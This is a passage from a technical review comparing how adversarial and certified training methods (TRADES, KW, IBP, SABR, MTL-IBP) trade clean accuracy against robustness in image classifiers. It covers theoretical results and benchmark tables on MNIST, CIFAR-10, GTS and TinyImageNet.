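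AT lowered clean error in three cases: on MNIST and GTS under ℓ∞, and on Fashion-MNIST under ℓ2. The two ℓ∞ gains are too small to mean much. The MNIST gain is nine images in 10,000, and in the 2020 paper the AT network's clean error on GTS is slightly higher than the standard network's (6.83 against 6.77 per cent). The Fashion-MNIST gain is more convincing, because the AT network's clean error of 8.10 per cent is lower than that of all three standard CNNs in the 2019 paper (8.86 to 9.50 per cent). AT helped most on a fully connected GTS network with one hidden layer, where training against ℓ∞ lowered clean error from 12.72 to 9.33 per cent.

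The baselines also vary. Croce and colleagues list two standard CNNs for CIFAR-10, with clean errors of 24.63 and 23.31 per cent. Adversarial training for ℓ∞ increases clean error by 2.4 points relative to the first and 3.7 points relative to the second.

### Can the data make robustness and accuracy conflict?

A defence might lower clean accuracy because the images themselves make robustness and accuracy incompatible, because training uses too few examples or a poorly chosen loss, or because the method forces the network to be simpler than robustness requires. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the first of these is possible.

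Their data have the same form as Tramèr and Boneh's example. One strong feature equals the label y with probability p, and d weak features are each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time.

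An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η, here 0.06, can shift the weak features so that their average gives the wrong label 99.9 per cent of the time. The attacker can't flip the strong feature, which is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95 per cent accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can escape the conflict. Let A be the probability that a classifier contradicts both kinds of feature when they indicate the same label, and B the probability that it follows the strong feature when they indicate different labels. On clean data the weak features always have the right distribution, so

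clean error = pA + (1 − p)B.

Under the attack they always have the wrong one. The classifier is then correct if it follows the strong feature when that feature is right, or contradicts both when the strong feature is wrong as well:

accuracy under attack = pB + (1 − p)A.

Because p is at least one half, accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy has at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack, and one with 96 per cent clean accuracy has at most 76 per cent.

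More data would not help, since even the best possible classifier for clean data fails under attack. But the proof assumes that the robust feature is imperfect, that many fragile features are together almost perfect, and that the radius is large enough to reverse them all. Whether photographs meet these conditions is an empirical question. The wide spacing between real images of different classes does not answer that question, because any two samples from different classes in the construction also almost certainly differ by far more than 2ε in some feature. A rule could therefore assign the right label to the whole ball around every sample in a finite set and still fail on new samples.

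Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, using linear classifiers that separate fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on the radius. They then trained standard classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they included more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is evidence of a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but only for linear classifiers, which give each pixel a fixed weight. With limited training data, some weak correlations may also be due to chance.

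### Data, network size and the choice of loss

Within the usual datasets, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, much as other ways of varying the training images do. With more images the benefit faded, and eventually the standard network became more accurate on clean images than the robust one. This suggests that a shortage of examples doesn't cause the whole loss of clean accuracy, because if it did, the loss should shrink as the training set grows.

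The transformer of Wu and colleagues, trained on a far larger set of mostly generated pictures, has a clean error of 4.24 per cent on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack raises its error to only 25.03 per cent at a radius of 8/255. The small CNNs in the shared test bed have clean errors of 27 per cent or more after training for a quarter of that radius. Unless AutoAttack badly overstates the transformer's robustness, a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the CIFAR-10 data can explain very little of the 10 to 14 points of clean accuracy lost with MMR and KW. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra training data from that of the much larger network. Network size alone matters, since the wide network of Mądry and colleagues lost much less clean accuracy than their simple one.

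The mixture of images in each batch also affects how much clean accuracy is lost. Tsipras and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD images only, and again with half PGD and half unaltered images, the mixture Croce and colleagues used for AT. The standard network had 92.20 per cent clean accuracy. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| ℓ∞ radius | Clean, half and half | Clean, PGD only | Under attack, half and half | Under attack, PGD only |
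|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.13 | 89.64 | 69.10 | 69.92 |
| 4/255 | 88.27 | 86.54 | 55.60 | 57.79 |
| 8/255 | 84.72 | 79.57 | 37.56 | 41.93 |

At 2/255, adversarial training lowered this network's clean accuracy by 2.1 or 2.6 points, close to the 2.4-point drop for the small CNN. At 8/255, mixing in unaltered images recovered 5.2 points of clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.4 points.

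TRADES, the loss behind many later adversarially trained networks, makes the balance adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the identity

robust error = clean error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within the radius of the decision boundary. TRADES gives each part its own term:

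L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)), with the maximum over all permitted δ.

The first term compares the prediction on the clean image with the label. The second compares the predictions on the clean and perturbed images with each other, so it penalises a change of mind even when the label is unknown. A large 1/λ favours stability and a small one favours clean accuracy. (The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the image itself the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.)

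Zhang and colleagues varied 1/λ for a residual network on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, which is about 8/255.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As 1/λ rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in accuracy under attack. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and adds 11.2 points under attack, while raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and adds 0.4. The attack was a 20-step PGD, so stronger attacks would probably lower the figures in the right-hand column. On MNIST, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

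A better loss function can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. On the wide network, TRADES with 1/λ = 1 had 88.64 per cent clean accuracy and 49.14 per cent under the 20-step attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30 and 47.04 per cent, so it did not need to lose all of the clean accuracy it lost to be as robust as it was.

The second term of TRADES needs no labels, so unlabelled images are easy to add. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version in which a standard network first labels the extra images. The robust network then learns to match those labels, both with and without a perturbation. If robust training loses accuracy because it has too few examples, the standard network's predictions can partly make up for the shortage.

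### The extra cost of certified training

None of this explains why certified training loses so much more clean accuracy than AT on the same images and network. Part of the extra loss is a trade for robustness, since on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, KW's robust error is provably lower than AT's. Much of the rest probably comes from over-regularisation, where a loose bound rules out functions that are robust, so training produces a simpler one.

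The two-input network shows how this can happen. Replacing both its hidden units with ReLU(x₁) let IBP certify the point (1, 0.5), which was already safe, at every radius below 0.5. If (0.2, 1) belongs to the same class, the original network classifies it correctly with a margin of 0.2, but the simpler network misclassifies it with a margin of −0.6.

Something similar may have happened on GTS. With standard training, the CNN in the 2019 comparison has a clean error of 7.11 per cent, against 12.72 for the fully connected network. After ℓ∞ training with KW, the CNN has the higher error, at 15.56 per cent against 13.99. AT preserves the CNN's advantage, at 6.84 per cent against 9.33. KW therefore seems to prevent the CNN from using the structure that made it more accurate.

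The seven-layer networks in Mao and colleagues' benchmark provide stronger evidence. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the IBP network has a higher error on clean images (32.5 per cent) than the PGD network has under AutoAttack (27.6 per cent). At 8/255, the IBP network's certified upper bound on adversarial error is 64.7 per cent, almost the same as the 64.1 per cent lower bound that AutoAttack gives for the PGD network. Their clean errors, however, are 51.5 and 21.3 per cent. If AutoAttack found most of the adversarial examples, IBP training added 30 points of clean error and provided a proof, but hardly any extra robustness.

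Weakening the IBP constraint also improves clean accuracy. In the tuning study by Kaulen and colleagues, one IBP network had 71.40 per cent clean and 55.54 per cent certified accuracy at 2/255. A network trained with SABR, which passes only a small box through the interval arithmetic, had 81.96 and 64.11 per cent. SABR raised clean accuracy by 10.6 points and certified accuracy by 8.6, so IBP's low clean accuracy was not necessary for certification. At 8/255 the same change brings little or no gain in certified accuracy, so this evidence that IBP over-regularises applies mainly to small radii.

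### Comparing fronts instead of single networks

Changing the settings of a method such as SABR produces many networks, some with higher clean accuracy and others with higher certified accuracy. The useful ones form the Pareto front, meaning that no other network from the same method does at least as well on both measures and better on one. If a paper reports a single network per method, the comparison depends on which point on each front its researchers chose.

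Kaulen and colleagues traced these fronts in 2026 for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, all on the seven-layer network. For each method and radius, the search worked as follows:

1. Fit one statistical model to the clean accuracies found so far and another to the certified accuracies, and use them to pick the settings most likely to extend the front.
2. Train a network with those settings and certify it with fast incomplete verifiers.
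3. Repeat this for 100 networks, run the whole search three times with different random seeds, and merge the fronts.
4. Run α,β-CROWN on the networks that remain, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, after thinning out near-duplicates.

The search covered the learning rate, the training schedule, the radius used in training and the balance between each method's losses. It excluded extreme networks, such as those with less than 60 per cent clean or 40 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The table shows two points from each front, as clean / certified accuracy in per cent.

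| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40 / 55.54 and 69.18 / 55.99 | 52.59 / 35.09 and 50.98 / 35.35 | 34.24 / 20.79 and 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.78 / 59.86 and 76.33 / 60.94 | 55.11 / 33.77 and 52.47 / 34.41 | 32.38 / 20.71 and 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 81.96 / 64.11 and 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 and 54.93 / 34.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 and 40.61 / 28.86 |
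| MTL-IBP | 79.95 / 63.99 and 79.87 / 64.54 | 55.29 / 34.49 and 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.80 / 30.45 and 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two smaller radii, Kaulen and colleagues recommend SABR for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. The TinyImageNet results support this best. Between MTL-IBP's last point and SABR's first, clean accuracy rises by 2.4 percentage points and certified accuracy falls by 3.3. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR's clean accuracy is up to two percentage points higher, but MTL-IBP's certified lead in the table is only 0.10. That lead could easily be chance, since the standard deviation across repeated training runs was as high as 0.5 percentage points. In CTBENCH's comparison of single networks, MTL-IBP had scored higher than SABR on both measures.

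At 8/255 this division no longer holds, and all four methods contribute to the combined front. According to the paper's text, IBP and CROWN-IBP give the best results at high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. In the points above, however, SABR has the highest clean accuracy and IBP the highest certified accuracy, though the gaps are too small for either order to mean much.

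Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent progress is smaller than earlier papers suggested. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP beat CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, by 11.2 points of clean accuracy and 7.3 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. After the new search, those leads fell to 3.5 and 3.6 points, so much of the apparent advance came from poor tuning of the older method. However, MTL-IBP's lead over plain IBP at the same radius barely changed. Kaulen and colleagues also say that progress at small radii was greater than previously assumed, especially in clean accuracy, and they see stagnation mainly at large radii.

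Several of the most important settings directly affect over-regularisation. IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when training gave the clean loss more weight for longer than had become usual. The main control was the size of the small box for SABR and the weight of the IBP loss for MTL-IBP. The fronts are somewhat optimistic, because the search chose its settings on the test images and trained each network only once, which favours lucky runs.

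The 2019 comparison gives one network per method, norm and architecture, so its clean errors have the same weakness. In Croce and colleagues' main comparison, MMR against ℓ2 raised the GTS network's clean error by 7.4 points. They trained another CNN on GTS with MMR against ℓ2 for their experiments on exact distances, and its clean error was 7.40 per cent, only 0.7 points above that of the standard network. Its certificates were probably weaker, but how much MMR raises clean error on this dataset clearly depends on the settings.

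The comparison also kept KW's training radius fixed, although changing it strongly affected clean error in tests by Tjeng and colleagues. On Fashion-MNIST under ℓ∞, MMR+AT has 7.2 points less clean error and 1.7 points less certified error than KW, but training KW at a slightly smaller radius might have recovered some of its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, KW has 3.5 points more clean error than MMR+AT but 6.2 points less certified error. A single result for each method cannot show which would be better at equal clean accuracy.
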